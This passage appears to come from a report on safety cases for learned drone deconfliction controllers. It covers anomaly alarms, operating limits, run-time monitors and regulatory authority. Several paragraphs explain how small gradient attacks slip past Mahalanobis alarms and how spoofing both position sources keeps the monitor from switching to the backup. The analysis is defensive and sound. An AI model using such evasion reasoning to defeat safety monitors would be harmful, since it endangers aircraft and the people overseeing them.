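Three specialists helped refine the questions, then answered them for their own projects. One project used learning to keep small drones away from obstacles and each other (deconfliction). Its designer proposed detecting unfamiliar or adversarial situations with alarms on individual variables and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation lies from the training data, accounting for the inputs' usual spread and correlation.

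With 20 independent inputs, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance averages 20 and typically varies by about 6. A gradient attack with ε = 0.2 adds only 20 × 0.2² = 0.8 on average, so the alarm would almost certainly miss it.

The alarm is more likely to detect an attack on closely related inputs. Suppose the difference between two speed readings normally has a standard deviation of 0.1. An attack that raises one reading by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2 changes the difference by 0.4, which adds about 16 to the squared distance. The alarm is therefore much better at detecting attacks that make the sensors disagree than attacks that keep them consistent.

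The specialist working on battery use and routes could not fully answer the same question, and assumed the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. The published table still shows a tick beside this answer. SAFE-RL can help designers find gaps, but a regulator would also need criteria for rejecting a weak answer.

### A sample case for one deconfliction function

In an illustrative case, a frozen policy resolves conflicts between delivery drones by changing their speed along fixed routes. The drones cruise at 20 metres per second and broadcast their positions once a second. Conventional software handles the inner loop.

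**Claim.** Within the operating limits, two drones pass within 100 metres of each other no more than once per 100,000 flight hours. The policy does not have to achieve this alone. If it brings drones to the switching boundary once per 100 flight hours, the monitor and backup may fail in one of every 1,000 such cases:

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts an established hazard analysis to reinforcement learning and applies it to drone navigation and landing. Analysts divide the task into parts, identify unsafe actions and work out how each could lead to a loss. They then change the training and repeat the analysis until the policy meets the safety criteria. For an air mobility controller, one unsafe action would be speeding up towards a crossing because a neighbouring aircraft whose messages have stopped arriving appears to be 100 metres further away than it is.

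**Operating limits.** The drone checks three conditions throughout the flight.

| Condition | Limit | Evidence | Check in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet loss, p | 10% over one minute | Measurements on each route, replayed in simulation | Count of messages from each known neighbour |
| Age of a neighbour's position | 5 seconds | Simulated outages just before the closest approach | Onboard timer |
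| Position error of each drone | 10 metres | Receiver trials on each route, with and without spoofing | Comparison with a second position source |

Regulators would need to limit message age as well as the average loss rate p, because long gaps between messages can be rare or frequent at the same p. At 10% independent loss, a drone misses five or more messages in a row from a given neighbour about once in 31 hours. If the same losses come in outages that last five messages on average, this happens every two minutes.

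A drone must also estimate the loss rate p from a small sample. One minute contains only 60 messages, so a link with a true loss rate of 5% will exceed the 10% limit in about 3% of one-minute checks. A longer window would reduce these false alarms, but the drone would take longer to detect a failing link.

**Run-time safeguard.** The backup brakes the drone to a hover. With the braking distances used earlier, two drones flying head-on must switch to the backup at a measured distance of 220 metres if their data are current and exact. The limit on data age adds 20 × 5 = 100 metres and the limit on position error adds 2 × 10 = 20 metres, so the monitor switches at 340 metres. It also switches if any condition exceeds its limit.

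The same argument can be used for different drones by changing the numbers. Hunter, Gohar and colleagues (2025) generate safety cases for individual small drones from a template with parameters, to support requests to enter controlled airspace (*A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces*). In this example, if both drones braked at 2 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the switching distance would rise from 340 to 440 metres.

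**Monitoring in service.** The operator records every switch to the backup, along with p and any disagreement between position sources. At the claimed rate, 1,000 flight hours should produce about ten switches at the distance boundary. If that rate is correct, only about one in 300 such periods would have twenty or more, so the authority could require the operator to suspend the policy when the count reaches twenty. The records should include each observation and action so investigators can rerun the policy on the same inputs.

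The limit on position error is probably the weakest step in the argument, because the evidence for it comes partly from the equipment under attack. False signals can shift a satellite receiver's reported position by a mile while the receiver still reports a small expected error. An attacker who also misleads the second position source can keep the monitor from switching to the backup, and the one-in-1,000 failure rate for the monitor and backup then no longer applies. The attacker can also provoke encounters between drones, so the policy may bring them together more often than once per 100 hours.

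The check on p also has a gap. A drone can count missing messages only from neighbours it has already detected, so it misses any aircraft whose broadcasts have never reached it. An onboard sensor could cover both gaps if it detects aircraft from more than 340 metres away.

### How much authority to approve

Regulators currently favour functions of roughly this size. The FAA proposes to start with minor functions and move to more critical ones as experience grows. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list conflict resolution, detect-and-avoid and drone traffic management among the uses of AI in aviation, but not inner-loop control. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable.

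Restricting the controller's function also limits what an attacker can make it do. The sample policy cannot leave its route, climb into other traffic or choose a speed outside the permitted range, whatever false data it receives. Engineers can check those restrictions in conventional code without understanding the neural network.

The argument for wider authority is that restrictions can cause accidents too. Interference over one district could push every drone there past its limits at once. If they all stop and hover, they block the routes and drain their batteries, and some may have to land wherever they are. A policy allowed to choose new routes might clear the area safely. The contingency-management simulation by Alvarez and colleagues partly supports this argument, since the learned agents brought more aircraft to a landing site than the hand-written rules did.

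EASA is considering how to credit such benefits. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 would allow the required assurance to drop by one level for a system that makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case.

Attackers make a net benefit much harder to demonstrate. A policy might prevent ten accidents a year in normal operation but also contain a weakness that lets one person cause twenty in an afternoon. The accident record would show a benefit until someone exploited that weakness.

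The same concept paper allows for shadow operations, in which a system processes real flight data without controlling the aircraft. These would show how a policy responds to actual message losses and faulty positions. But the policy's decisions would not affect the flight, so they could not reveal whether small errors would compound.

Present evidence better supports bounded functions, at least for deconfliction between small drones. A learned inner loop on a passenger aircraft would probably need level A assurance, two levels above the limit in the SAE and EUROCAE draft. For the sample function, an authority could relax one limit at a time. Raising the permitted p from 10% to 20% would require new evidence about outages and the policy's response to them. The braking calculation would stay the same as long as the limits on age and position error did not change.
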